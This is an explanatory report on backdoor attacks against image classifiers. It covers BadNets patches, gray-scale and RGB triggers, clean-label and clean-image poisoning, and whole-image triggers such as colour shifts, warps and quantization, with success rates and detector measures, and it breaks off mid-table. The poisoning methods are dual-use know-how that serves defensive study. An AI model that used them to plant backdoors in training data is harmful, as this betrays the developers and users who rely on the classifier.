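# Gray-scale, RGB and clean-label backdoor triggers in image classifiers, and why detectors fare differently on them

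## What is a backdoor in an image classifier?

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden behaviour that makes the model output a class chosen by an attacker, called the target class, whenever an image contains a particular change, called the trigger. The model classifies all other images normally. The trigger might be a small coloured square in one corner, a faint pattern over the whole picture or a slight distortion of it. When the trigger is present, the model might label a stop sign "speed limit" or a frog "truck". Some papers call a backdoor a "Trojan". *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first published demonstrations in neural networks to 2017.

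Backdoors are a practical concern because few developers make every part of a classifier themselves. They collect images from the internet, rent computing power from outside companies or download models trained by others, and each of these steps gives outsiders some influence over the classifier. The usual check, measuring accuracy on held-out test images, does little to reveal a backdoor because none of those images contains the trigger. Researchers have therefore built backdoor detectors, which work much better on some triggers than on others.

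### Images, labels and shortcuts

A computer stores a colour image as an array of numbers with a height, a width and three channels (red, green and blue). Each number usually runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "frog", "ship" and "truck". *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, each 32 pixels high and 32 wide. Each image is therefore 3,072 numbers, and each class has 5,000 training images.

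CIFAR-10 is convenient but not realistic. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that over 73% had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a harder benchmark.

A classifier computes one score per class from the array and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores depend on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the classifier's outputs with the labels people gave the training images and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the disagreement.

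This procedure doesn't specify which features of an image should matter. If most ships in the training set float on blue water, blue water helps to predict "ship", and the classifier may rely on it. A backdoor is a shortcut of this kind that someone has planted deliberately. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, attribute the attack to the "excessive learning ability" of neural networks, which can learn a link between a pattern and a label even when it is irrelevant to the task.

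### BadNets, the simplest attack

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor with simple changes to the training data. To apply the method to CIFAR-10, the attacker would pick a target class, such as "truck", and a trigger, such as a small white square. They would stamp the square into the bottom right corner of a few hundred training images from other classes, such as frogs, cats and ships, and change the labels of those images to "truck". Somebody would then train a classifier on the whole training set in the ordinary way. The classifier would still label a new photograph of a frog "frog", but would output "truck" if the attacker stamped the same square on it.

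The altered training images are called poisoned images. Because their labels are false, this is a poisoned-label attack (also called "dirty-label" in many papers). Clean-label attacks leave every label correct, so they have to make the classifier learn the trigger in another way.

The attack works because the objects in the poisoned images don't predict their labels. Some images show frogs and others show cats, but all are labeled "truck". The white square is the one feature they share, so the model can easily reduce its training error on them by learning to associate the square with "truck". This association adds almost no error on the clean images, where the square does not appear.

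A short formula describes the stamping:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

Here x is the original image, d is the trigger pattern, which sets the trigger's colour, and x′ is the stamped image. The mask m sets the trigger's location and has one value for each pixel position. The pattern replaces the original pixel where m is 1, and the original stays where m is 0. A white 3 × 3 square has m = 1 at nine of the 1,024 positions, and d = 255 in all three channels at those nine. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) also uses a single mask for height and width and a pattern that may differ between channels.

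Values of m between 0 and 1 mix the two images. With m = 0.2, an original value of 100 and a pattern value of 255 give 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. A low value of m across the whole picture produces a faint overlay instead of a patch. Some papers define the mask the other way round. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), for example, a mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel.

Gu and colleagues first tried the attack on MNIST, using either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. For the single pixel, they tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor, and the backdoored network failed to give the false label to at most 0.09% of the digits with the added pixel. This was an easy case because the researchers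 had checked that the corner is always dark in clean MNIST images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

They then used photographs of American traffic signs, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Depending on the trigger, the poisoned networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the unpoisoned network and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the poisoned ones. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it shows that a physical object can act as a trigger.

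Gu and colleagues also looked inside the networks. In the MNIST models, some first-layer filters (small pattern-matchers that slide across the image) appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign models, where the trigger appeared at many sizes and angles, but those models had groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. A detector can look for traces like these. When the researchers retrained the final layers of a poisoned network to recognise Swedish signs, the same neurons still responded to the trigger. The retrained network's accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it.

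### Measuring an attack

Three numbers describe how well an attack works and how much tampering it took.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants it to stay close to the accuracy of a model without a backdoor, or the developer may reject the backdoored one.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues exclude images that already belong to that class, which leaves 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If the target class is "truck", a truck image classified as "truck" is not evidence of a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not state this exclusion and defines the ASR as a probability over the whole test set. Read this way, a CIFAR-10 model without a backdoor would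 have an ASR of about 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class.

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned images divided by the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 1% means 500 images. Some papers divide by the size of the target class instead. If a clean-label attack alters 500 pictures of trucks, it has poisoned 1% of the training set but 10% of the target class. It cannot poison more than 10% of the training set, because only 10% of the images are trucks. In this report, the poisoning rate refers to the whole training set unless otherwise stated.

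In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet18, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. Their measurements show how little effort a BadNets attack takes.

| Training set | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 94.7% | – |
| 0.3% poisoned | 150 | 94.7% | 100% |
| 5% poisoned | 2,500 | 94.5% | 100% |

With 150 poisoned images, the attack did not change clean accuracy at the precision reported. Results on one dataset may not hold on another, however. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the same poisoning rate of 0.3% gave an ASR of 86.7%.

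The model's architecture can matter even more. WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, reached 98.5% on the ResNet18 but only 22.1% on a vision transformer. Tajalli and colleagues warn against reading such cases as well-hidden backdoors. If an attack has mostly failed, a detector has little to find, so a miss should not count for much.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

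A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which also makes a classifier fail through a small change to an image. An adversarial example exploits a weakness in a model that nobody has tampered with, and Gu and colleagues compare such weaknesses to bugs. The attacker has to work out a suitable change for a finished model, often by querying it many times. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern freely and interferes before the model goes into use, then only needs to apply the pattern to an image.

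A model without a backdoor can also have "universal" weaknesses, where one pattern misleads it on many different images. A detector that searches a trained model for a trigger may find one of these natural weaknesses instead. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) argues that such detectors rely on an unstated intuition that patches able to fool a model without a backdoor are large relative to the image, while backdoor triggers are small. That intuition describes typical cases and does not hold for a trigger that covers the entire image.

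### What the attacker controls

BadNets requires access only to the training data, but other attackers have access to more. Li and colleagues describe three common situations, which also determine where a defender can look.

| Situation | What the attacker can change | Where the defender can look |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uses someone else's dataset | Training images, and possibly their labels | Training data, finished model, incoming images |
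| The developer pays an outside platform to do the training | Training data and training procedure | Finished model, incoming images |
| The developer downloads a trained model | Everything up to and including the weights | Finished model (if its files are available), incoming images |

Besides adding poisoned images, an attacker who runs the training can change the quantity that training minimises, or develop the trigger and the weights together so that they suit each other. An attacker who controls the weights may not need poisoned images. Li and colleagues cite an attack that flipped 84 bits out of the 88 million that store the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Tajalli and colleagues tested another attack, DFBA, which writes the backdoor directly into one channel in each layer of the network. Its ASR was 100% on all four of their datasets. Inspecting the training data cannot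 reveal such a backdoor, because the data are clean.

The same problem arises with an outside platform. The developer may still have the original dataset and find nothing wrong with it, because the platform altered its own copy.

### Where the defender can look

A defender can search the training data for poisoned images, either to remove them before they do damage or to remove them afterwards and retrain. This requires the training set and usually the means to train a model on it, since many methods examine how a trained network responds to each image. Some methods also require a small set of images that the defender knows to be clean.

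A defender examining a finished model tries to determine whether it contains a backdoor. Some methods require the model's weights and the activity of individual neurons, while others require only its outputs. Most also need some clean images. Abad and colleagues call a clean reserve set a standard assumption in the field, although someone who has just downloaded a model may not have one. For several of the defences in their benchmark, Wu and colleagues set aside 5% of the training data as clean images, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

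**Incoming images.** The defender leaves the model in service and checks each new image for a trigger. This requires access to the running model and to the images people submit, and many methods again use a few clean images for comparison. Speed also matters. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot wait long for the result of a check on a road sign. Checking incoming images can reveal a backdoor only once someone submits an image with the trigger.

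Detectors for training data and incoming images flag individual images, while model detectors flag whole models. The same measures apply to both. The detection rate is the share of poisoned images, triggered images or backdoored models that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images or clean models that it flags. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

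When poisoned images are rare, even a detector with a high detection rate can flag more clean images than poisoned ones. Suppose 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set is poisoned, and a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It finds 450 of the 500 poisoned images but also flags 2,475 clean ones, and the 50 poisoned images it misses may be enough to keep the backdoor working.

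## What kinds of trigger are there, and what do "gray-scale" and "RGB" mean?

Researchers often test backdoor detectors on attacks grouped under short names, such as "gray-scale", "RGB" and "clean-label" in *Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). "Gray-scale" and "RGB" describe the trigger's colours, while "clean-label" means that the poisoned images keep their correct labels, whatever the trigger looks like.

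In a gray-scale trigger, each pixel of the patch has equal red, green and blue values. Black (0, 0, 0), mid-gray (128, 128, 128) and white (255, 255, 255) all qualify, so the white square in the BadNets example is a gray-scale trigger. In an RGB trigger, the three values can differ, so the patch can contain any colours. An attacker can use either kind of patch with false or correct labels.

Gu and colleagues used both white pixels and a yellow Post-it note as triggers, with false labels. Turner, Tsipras and Madry published an early clean-label attack in 2019. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes its trigger as a hand-made black-and-white patch, which makes it gray-scale. A clean-label attack with an RGB patch is harder to identify. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) lists a 2020 attack by Saha and colleagues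 as clean-label, and Abad and colleagues describe its trigger as a "random pixel pattern". The trigger is RGB if the random values differ between channels, but neither description gives the colours.

| | False labels (poisoned-label) | Correct labels (clean-label) |
|---|---|---|
| Gray-scale patch | White square or bright pixels (BadNets) | Black-and-white patch (Turner, Tsipras and Madry) |
| RGB patch | Yellow Post-it note (BadNets) | Random pixel pattern (Saha and colleagues), if coloured |

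In their experiment, Chen and colleagues use the gray-scale trigger in what they call the basic backdoor attack, which relies on false labels. If a detector does worse on their clean-label attack than on their gray-scale one, the cause could be the labels, the patch or both.

### How many numbers make up a patch

A 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 25 pixels with three channel values each, so it overwrites 75 numbers. The attacker can set all 75 independently in an RGB patch but only 25 in a gray-scale patch, because each gray-scale value is repeated in all three channels. For example, a gray-scale pixel might be (200, 200, 200), and an RGB pixel might be (255, 0, 120).

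Each number can take 256 values, so there are more than 10^60 possible gray-scale patches of this size and more than 10^180 possible RGB patches. Every gray-scale patch is also an RGB patch, because an RGB patch can have the same values in all three channels.

A gray-scale patch is no fainter than an RGB patch with the same dimensions, and both cover 2.4% of the image. In the stamping formula, they have the same mask m and differ only in the pattern d. Chen and colleagues write this formula with a separate mask value for each channel, which also allows a trigger that overwrites only the red values.

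Attackers don't have to use all of this freedom. A plain white square has one free value, and a plain green square has three. "RGB trigger" can therefore mean a plain green square or a pattern of 75 random values, and a classifier may learn one more easily than the other. A result for "RGB triggers" applies most directly to the pattern the researchers tested.

### Gray patches and gray data sets

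A gray patch on a colour photograph is different from a patch on an image that has no colour. MNIST images have only one channel, so a 5 × 5 patch on a handwritten digit consists of 25 numbers and can only be gray. This is why the bright pixels that Gu and colleagues added to MNIST were gray.

The distinction affects how much a patch stands out. In a colour photograph, a pixel's three channel values usually differ at least slightly. A block of 25 pixels, each with three exactly equal values, is therefore unusual, and a classifier could in principle use that as a clue. On MNIST, every pixel is gray, so the patch can stand out only through its brightness, shape or position. Results for "gray-scale triggers" on CIFAR-10 therefore may not carry over to MNIST, or vice versa.

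Researchers can also store gray images in three channels by repeating the same values in each. Abad and colleagues converted MNIST this way to fit networks built for colour images. The digits still looked gray, but the images could now hold a coloured patch.

### What is known about patch colour

Most papers on backdoor attacks test only one or two trigger colours, so they can't show whether colour matters. A 2023 study by Abad and colleagues varied a patch's colour and three of its other properties, using BadNets attacks with a plain square and false labels.

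| Setting | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Data set | MNIST, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) |
| Network | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152 |
| Side of the square | 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width |
| Position | Middle or one of the four corners |
| Colour | Black, white or green (102, 179, 92) |
| Poisoning rate | 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% |

They ran each combination five times, which gives the 10,800 backdoored models they report. However, they also write that they used green only on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which would leave 9,600. The two totals differ only in the number of MNIST models.

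Abad and colleagues don't describe their colours as gray-scale and RGB, but black and white are gray-scale and green is RGB. Their study therefore compares the two types with the other settings held equal, although green is the only non-gray colour. They picked the green at random to avoid the extreme values of black and white.

No colour worked best everywhere. On MNIST, white squares in the corners produced a working backdoor, but black ones rarely did, because the corners of MNIST images are already black and a black square there changes almost nothing. On TinyImageNet, squares in the corners mostly had an ASR of around 0%, though the largest green ones reached up to 40%. Squares in the middle worked in all colours and were most effective in green.

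The results on CIFAR-10 depended on the network. With GoogLeNet, a 4% square and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the ASR rose from about 10% for a black square to almost 90% for a white one. A model without a backdoor would also score about 10%. The black square was in the top right corner and the white one in the bottom left, but Abad and colleagues found no noticeable difference between corners for squares this small. They also report the same pattern with both squares in the top right corner, though they give no figure for it.

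The MNIST result suggests that contrast with the usual background matters more than whether a patch is gray or coloured. Black and white patches are both gray-scale, yet they gave opposite results in the same corners. Contrast may also explain green's advantage on TinyImageNet, but the study did not test this.

Size had a larger effect than the poisoning rate. In one setting with a ResNet and a 1% poisoning rate, enlarging a black square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the ASR from 40% to over 90%. Even an 8% square is slightly smaller, relative to the image, than a 3 × 3 pixel square on an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph. The effect of position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small squares worked worse in the middle than in the corners, but on TinyImageNet the middle was the only reliable place. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because objects in TinyImageNet are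 often off-centre.

These numbers come from transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network trained on other images and retrains only part of it. Abad and colleagues left nearly all the weights fixed in three of the networks. The backdoor did not work at all in AlexNet this way, so they retrained more of its layers. They conclude that planting a backdoor is easier when the whole network is trained from scratch. The trigger's colour, size and position may matter less then, because training can adapt the early layers to the trigger.

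### Shifting the colour of the whole image

An attack can also use colour without using a patch. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, add the same small shift to every pixel of the image:

p′ = p + t

Here p is a pixel's three colour values and t is a shift of three numbers. If t is (12, −6, 0), a pixel of (120, 90, 60) becomes (132, 84, 60), and the whole photograph becomes slightly redder. It still looks like an ordinary photograph taken in different light.

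This is a colour trigger but not an RGB patch. It adjusts every pixel of the image (1,024 in CIFAR-10), whereas a patch replaces the pixels in one location. It has only three free values, compared with 75 for a 5 × 5 RGB patch.

A computer can describe colours in several ways besides red, green and blue. Jiang and colleagues present their main results in a system called LUV, which separates lightness from colour. They used a search program to find a colour shift that a network learns easily but that keeps the photographs looking natural. The attack uses false labels, and the attacker needs to control only the training images and their labels.

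| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB (traffic signs) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 93.8% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| 5% | 97.6% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| 10% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The table gives the ASR. Clean accuracy fell somewhat as the poisoning rate rose. On CIFAR-10, it was 90.1% without an attack, 89.8% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 87.6% at 10%. Searching for a good shift helped but wasn't essential, since random shifts still reached an ASR of between 83.5% and 92.0% at a poisoning rate of 5%. A patch can work with far fewer poisoned images. Tajalli and colleagues needed only 150 to reach an ASR of 100% with BadNets on CIFAR-10, although they trained their network differently.

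*Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023) repeats the attack in five other colour systems, including plain red, green and blue, where the ASR at a poisoning rate of 5% was 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and between 92.8% and 99.3% on the other three data sets. It also applies the attack to gray data sets, where it can shift only brightness. The ASR was 99.3% on MNIST and 99.6% on FashionMNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothes. That a "colour" attack can work on images without colour is another reason not to treat it as a kind of RGB trigger.

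### Overlays, warps and other whole-image triggers

A colour shift is one of many triggers that cover the entire image. The best known of the others is probably Blend, a 2017 attack that faintly mixes a second picture into every image. In the stamping formula, this means m is low everywhere. Li and colleagues note that the second picture can be just weak random noise.

A reflection trigger also adds a second picture, but makes it look like a reflection in a window pane. The standard example is Refool. Li and colleagues place it among the attacks with false labels, while *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* lists it as clean-label. A reflection can be used with either kind of label, so the trigger's appearance doesn't show which classification is right.

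Some attackers design the pattern in the frequency domain, which represents an image as a sum of waves, with broad waves for large areas of light and dark and fine waves for sharp detail. Changing the strength of a few waves changes many pixels slightly. Li and colleagues cite two attacks of this type and class them as invisible.

WaNet uses a warp as its trigger, moving parts of the image by small distances instead of adding a pattern, as if the photograph were printed on rubber and stretched slightly. The attacker creates a random map of these movements once and applies it to every image. Because the colours come from the original image, the change is hard to see in a smooth area and shows up mainly along edges.

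Quantization reduces the number of colour levels. Wang, Zhai and Ma, in *BppAttack*, cut each channel from 256 levels to 32, which takes five bits per value where the original takes eight. They round each value x to the nearest remaining level:

x′ = round(x / 255 × 31) / 31 × 255

The levels are roughly eight units apart, so rounding moves a value by at most about four. For example, an original value of 100 becomes about 99. Rounding alone can produce visible bands in smooth areas such as the sky, so Wang and colleagues add dithering, a standard technique that passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours so that the area keeps its average colour. The changes are so small that a model does not learn the backdoor well from ordinary training on poisoned images, so the attacker must also control the training procedure.

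A style trigger changes the look of the whole scene. DFST uses a neural network that translates pictures from one style into another, and Jiang and colleagues describe its trigger as a weather condition. They also list DFST among the attacks that require control over training. Photo filters like those on Instagram are a simpler kind of style trigger.

A trigger that covers the whole image can still be easy to see. Wang and colleagues showed 40 people a mix of 25 traffic-sign images and altered copies of them, after explaining how each attack works. The participants mistook 4.2% of the images with a patch for clean ones, 2.3% of those altered by Blend, and 5.2% of those with reflections. They missed 42.0% of the warped images and 50.7% of the quantized ones, about the same as guessing. The test used small images and people who knew what to look for, so careless observers would probably miss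 more.

Subtle triggers are often harder to teach. Abad and colleagues also tested WaNet and ISSBA, an attack that hides a short string of text in each image as faint noise. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the highest ASR was 59% for WaNet and 90% for ISSBA, compared with 99% for a plain square. At 0.5%, they reached at most 12% and 50%. These figures again come from mostly fixed networks. When Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full control over training, WaNet reached 99.6% on CIFAR-10, so the same trigger can look weak or strong depending on how much control the attacker has.

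### Fixed and sample-specific triggers

A BadNets patch looks the same on every image, whereas a sample-specific trigger changes the pixels differently in each one. In the Input-Aware attack, a second neural network generates a pattern for each image. ISSBA also uses a network, which encodes the attacker's string in the image as faint noise. This noise varies from image to image even though the string stays the same.

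WaNet is also sample-specific in this sense. It moves pixels the same way in every image, but the resulting changes in pixel values depend on the image. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the changes made to one image do not activate the backdoor when added to another.

This property matters to defenders because many detectors are built on the assumption that all triggered images share one pattern. It also makes the attacker's task harder. Zhu and colleagues took three images poisoned by ISSBA, calculated how each differed from its original and used each difference as a fixed trigger for all images. They did the same with WaNet. The fixed triggers had a higher ASR than the original attacks at every poisoning rate tested, by more than 30 percentage points at low rates such as 1%. Since the fixed patterns came from the original attacks, the likely cause is that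 the network is trained on the same pattern repeatedly and does not have to learn a general rule.

Zhu and colleagues also tried both attacks with correct labels on 100 classes of ImageNet. They poisoned 80% of the target class, and the ASR was never above 2.2%.

| Attack with correct labels | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 2.16% | 0.96% |
| ISSBA | 0.90% | 0.90% |

With 100 classes, about 1% of the test images belong to the target class, so these attacks had essentially failed. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary features of the target class, which already predict the correct label, so the network hardly needs to learn a weak trigger. The small number of poisoned images may also have contributed. Each class had 500 training images, so 80% of one class is 400 images, or 0.8% of the training set.

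They argue that a sample-specific trigger can work with correct labels if it changes something that belongs in the picture, such as a person's hairstyle. Such a change can be large without looking suspicious. Li and colleagues call this kind of trigger semantic, meaning it is a natural part of what the image shows.

### Physical triggers, source classes and targets

Most experiments add the trigger to an image file, but some attackers could place it in front of the camera, as with the yellow Post-it on a stop sign. Abbasi and colleagues also list sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts, and report that such triggers can work well but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. A colour shift can also be physical. *Appendix for Color Backdoor* reports an ASR of over 98% on ImageNet with an iPhone 13 flashlight as the trigger. It does not describe how the distance or surrounding light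 varied, so the result may not hold in other conditions.

A backdoor may respond to images of any class or only to images of one source class. With a single source class, a sticker might change a classifier's output from "stop sign" to "speed limit" but have no effect on other signs. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind called CIB, which redirects images from one source class to one target class in a task where each image can have several labels.

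A backdoor can also have several target classes. In an all-to-one attack, the model gives every triggered image the same label, while in an all-to-all attack the label depends on the image's true class. Wang and colleagues make the model output the next class number, so it labels a triggered image of class 3 as class 4.

| Data set | Clean accuracy (all-to-all) | ASR, all-to-one | ASR, all-to-all |
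|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| GTSRB | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| CelebA (faces) | 78.8% | 100.0% | 78.7% |

The table gives their results for BppAttack. The all-to-all ASR stays just below the clean accuracy on every data set, as expected, since the model has to recognise the true class before it can give the next one. A low ASR for an all-to-all attack may therefore reflect a hard classification task rather than a weak trigger.

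### Attacks that change only the labels

In a clean-image attack, the reverse of a clean-label attack, the attacker falsifies labels but leaves every training image unchanged. This could happen if a company collects its own photographs and pays an outside firm to label them.

Since the attacker can't add a trigger to the training images, they have to find one that is already there. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* gives the example of photographs taken on cloudy days. If the attacker labels all of these as the target class, the classifier may learn to associate clouds with the target class.

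The actual attack uses a less obvious feature. The attacker scores each training image by a weighted sum of the pixel values in a small square in the bottom right corner, then gives the target label to the images with the highest scores. For a 1% poisoning rate, they relabel the top 1%. Once the classifier is in use, some unmodified images will score high enough by chance to activate the backdoor. For other images, the attacker slightly adjusts the pixels in the corner until the score is high enough. The paper measures a natural attack success rate (ASR) for the first group and a manual ASR for the second.

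The score applies the same weights to red, green and blue, so the most efficient adjustment adds the same amount to all three channels, much like a very faint gray-scale patch. The trigger appears in this form only in the images the attacker submits later, so searching the training images for an added pattern would find nothing.

However, a drop in clean accuracy can be another sign of false labels. If 5% of the training images share the chosen feature, about 5% of ordinary test images will too, and the classifier will tend to mislabel them, so clean accuracy falls roughly in line with the poisoning rate. Xu and colleagues report that an earlier method needed a poisoning rate of 10% to reach an average ASR of 50.9% over six data sets, and that clean accuracy fell by 8.6 percentage points.

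Xu and colleagues' own attack searches for a natural feature, such as a background colour, that is easy to recognise and has little to do with the class. It reached an average attack success rate of 92.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The earlier methods also failed on MNIST. Xu and colleagues suspect that gray images with few features offer too little material for a natural trigger, but they didn't test this separately.

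### How published taxonomies divide the field

Two taxonomies from 2025 also treat labels as separate from the trigger's appearance. Abbasi and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which the attacker plants the backdoor, the type of trigger, the labels, how the model represents the backdoor internally and the task under attack. They divide triggers into patches, blended patterns (including those in the frequency domain), semantic triggers and transformations such as warps. The survey has no separate category for colour, so gray-scale and RGB patches belong to the same group.

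Abbasi and colleagues note that one attack may belong under several headings. They discuss Input-Aware both as an attack on training and as one that takes place when the model is in use, because the attack's network produces a new pattern for each incoming image.

The taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, covers attacks on machine learning in general (NIST, 2025). It sorts attacks on training by their objective. Availability attacks make the model worse at everything, targeted attacks change its answers on a few chosen examples, and backdoor attacks are a separate category. It also lists what an attacker may control, including training data, labels, source code and the model itself.

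NIST defines clean-label poisoning as poisoning in which the attacker doesn't control the labels. Its example is malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a shared database but antivirus software assigns the labels. NIST describes clean-label versions of both availability and targeted attacks, neither of which needs a trigger, so the term doesn't name a type of trigger and isn't specific to backdoors. This report uses a slightly different definition, based on whether the labels are correct. The two definitions can disagree because an attacker who could change the labels might leave them correct to avoid attention.

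The table below lists each attack's trigger type and the labels and access it normally uses. Many of these combinations are conventional rather than technically necessary. For example, WaNet's designers assumed full control over training, but Zhu and colleagues ran a version that needs only poisoned data.

| Trigger type | What changes in the pixels | Are the labels false? | Access the attacker needs |
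|---|---|---|---|
| Gray-scale patch | A small area takes fixed values, equal in all three channels | Yes in BadNets, no in clean-label attacks | Training images, plus labels if false |
| RGB patch | A small area takes fixed values that may differ between channels | Yes in BadNets, no in clean-label attacks | Training images, plus labels if false |
| Colour shift (Color Backdoor) | Every pixel moves by the same three values | Yes | Training images and labels |
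| Overlay (Blend) | A second picture or noise mixes faintly into every pixel | Yes | Training images and labels |
| Reflection (Refool) | A second picture appears as a reflection | Sources disagree | Training images, plus labels if false |
| Frequency pattern | Many pixels change by small amounts | Yes | Training images and labels |
| Warp (WaNet) | Parts of the image move by small distances | Yes | Training images and labels; in the original version, also the training procedure |
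| Quantization (BppAttack) | Values round to fewer colour levels, with dithering | Yes | Training images, labels and training procedure |
| Style (DFST) | The whole scene takes on another look, such as different weather | Yes | Training images, labels and training procedure |
| Hidden string (ISSBA) | Faint noise that differs from image to image | Yes | Training images and labels |
| Generated pattern (Input-Aware) | A visible pattern that differs from image to image | Yes | Training images, labels and training procedure |
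| Natural feature (clean-image attack) | Nothing during training; small changes or none in later images | Yes | Training labels, and a view of the images |

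## How can a backdoor be planted when every label is correct?

A BadNets attack works because only the trigger predicts the false labels. If an attacker instead stamps a white square on an image of a deer and keeps the label "deer", the classifier can predict the label from the animal and ignore the square.

Attackers might accept this handicap because false labels are easy to notice. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2018) put 100 poisoned images with false labels into the CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000. They trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images and looked at the 300 training images whose labels it rated least likely. These included more than 20 of the poisoned images, whose labels were visibly wrong.

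### Why simple stamping is weak

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry also tried the obvious alternative of stamping the BadNets pattern only on images that already belong to the target class. They published fuller results in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019). They made each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes the target in turn and stamped up to all 5,000 of its training images. With 1,250 stamped images, a quarter of the class, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one class. The attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 stamped images, whereas about 75 were enough when the labels were false.

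Turner and colleagues give two reasons why the classifier links the stamp only weakly to the label. The classifier can recognise the stamped images without using the stamp, and most images of the class don't have one.

When all 5,000 images in the target class were stamped, the classifier relied completely on the stamp and misclassified unstamped images of that class. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) write that the attacker needs a trigger that is sufficient for the target class but not necessary for it.

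### Using a pattern that is easy to learn

One way is to choose a pattern that the network learns easily even when it doesn't need it to classify the image. Barni and colleagues gave handwritten digits from MNIST a brightness ramp that rises from left to right by at most 30 of the 255 levels. MNIST digits have a nearly uniform dark background, where a network can easily detect the ramp but a person can hardly see it.

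They altered between 20% and 40% of one digit's training images and left the labels unchanged. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the ASR when the ramp was as strong at test time as in training, and the second is the ASR with a test-time ramp of 80 levels.

| Share of target digit altered | Target "2" | Target "4" | Target "7" | Target "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% / 93% | 23% / 44% | 28% / 55% | 67% / 89% |
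| 30% | 71% / 92% | 67% / 90% | 49% / 87% | 73% / 92% |
| 40% | 85% / 97% | 69% / 92% | 70% / 90% | 91% / 99% |

The result depended heavily on the target digit, and the attack quickly stopped working below 20%. The second figures are higher because an attacker can train the network on a faint pattern and later use a stronger one.

A ramp did not work on photographs of traffic signs, where it disappears among the other details, so Barni and colleagues used a sine wave instead, which appears as six faint vertical stripes. They added the same values to all three colour channels, so the stripes are gray in the same sense as a gray-scale patch, but they cover the whole image. The network learned to detect the stripes, but in many cases they had to be much stronger at test time than in training to change its prediction. The reported averages cover only the seven sign classes that were easiest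 to attack, so they overstate how well the method works on signs in general.

In *Are You Tampering With My Data?* (2018), Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues used a much smaller pattern but applied it to every image of a class. They chose one pixel position at random and set its blue value to 0, which changes one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. The trigger is coloured because the red and green values stay the same. At test time, they made the same change to images of a second class and counted how many the network misclassified.

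| Network | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, altered training | SVHN (house numbers), normal training | SVHN, altered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
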